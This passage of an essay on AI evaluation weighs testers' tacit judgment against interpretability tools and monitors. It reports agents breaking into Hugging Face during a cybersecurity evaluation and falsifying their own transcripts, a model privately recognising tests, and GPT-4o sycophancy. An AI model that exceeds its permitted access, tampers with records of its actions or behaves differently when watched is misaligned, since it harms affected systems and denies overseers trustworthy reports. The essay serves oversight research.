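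Knowledge of one model can also mislead people about its successor. In every assessment that isolated a model's decision-making, Mythos Preview appeared to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6. A tester who knew the older model well could have correctly judged the new one more careful and still underestimated the danger. The new model was more capable, and staff gave it more ambitious work, so its rare reckless actions could do more damage.

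Few people have this kind of knowledge, and a company loses it when they leave. They also can't easily apply it to behavior that a model conceals. Anthropic's white-box analysis suggested that in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral test suite, Mythos Preview had privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. A tester who read only the text would have missed the cases where the model didn't mention this.

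cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a later measure, which counts a transcript only if the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 43% on this measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without one, a tester can't know how far to discount a reassuring conversation.

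Human judgment also doesn't scale to large numbers of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. At half an hour per transcript, one person would need 16 working weeks to read them all once. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

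The investigators couldn't query the main model, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined its internals. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it. This is a fair warning not to assume the internals contain nothing just because no evidence has come from them. But Henry also accepts that the tools are immature, and quotes an admission from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most current techniques struggle with long tasks in complex environments. The nearest remedy was a simpler one, OpenAI's automated monitor of written reasoning. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running.

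### Making it usable

Several of these limits look less serious if companies record and test tacit knowledge. Regulators could then check a tester's scores even if they can't inspect the tester's reasons. A model with five updates a year yields only ten launch forecasts in two years, which is too few to judge a tester by, so testers would also have to predict hundreds of particular replies. Even a good score would be weak evidence about disasters that have never happened.

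Pooling several people's judgments makes a company less dependent on any one of them, and it can be accurate. Five frequent users together misjudged only one of 300 articles. But pooling doesn't help when they all miss the same thing, such as a chatbot internally representing a conversation as a likely test without mentioning it.

People can also turn a hunch into an explicit test. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Anyone at the company can now run such a test on the next model, even without a feel for how it behaves. But OpenAI learned what to test for from the failed launch, because the testers' warning had been too vague. Companies would get more from their testers by pressing them, before release, to say exactly what feels wrong and to find a conversation that shows it.

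AI systems may acquire similar skills. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties that tested its biological weapons safeguards from April to September, and declared the goal completed in October. The comparison covers only one kind of safeguard, and finding jailbreaks isn't the same as forecasting behavior. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on thousands of experiments are closer to an artificial experienced user.

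An automated forecaster of this kind could monitor thousands of agents at once, and the company could copy it instead of waiting for people to gain experience. But it would still learn from visible behavior, so it would get no more feedback on concealed behavior than people do. Its knowledge would be spread over billions of weights, so it would be no easier to inspect than a tester's.

### How laboratories weigh the two

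AI labs have given testers' impressions a larger role since the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings about a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a launch, and said hands-on testing should count for more in the final decision. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them directly. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was its first to include a section called "Impressions", with outputs that staff found striking or revealing. Anthropic explained that each model has its own character, which regular users know well, and that formal evaluations often miss the subtler aspects of it.

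Interpretability teams have meanwhile moved toward practical work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now focuses more on research that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of the monitors on Anthropic's deployed models, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

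Anthropic also wants its tools to help explain incidents. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act. Predicting behavior better than experienced users do matters less here, because investigators already know what the model did. But the tools would have to connect a cause with its effect, which the descriptions from Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder almost never did in CHIVE.
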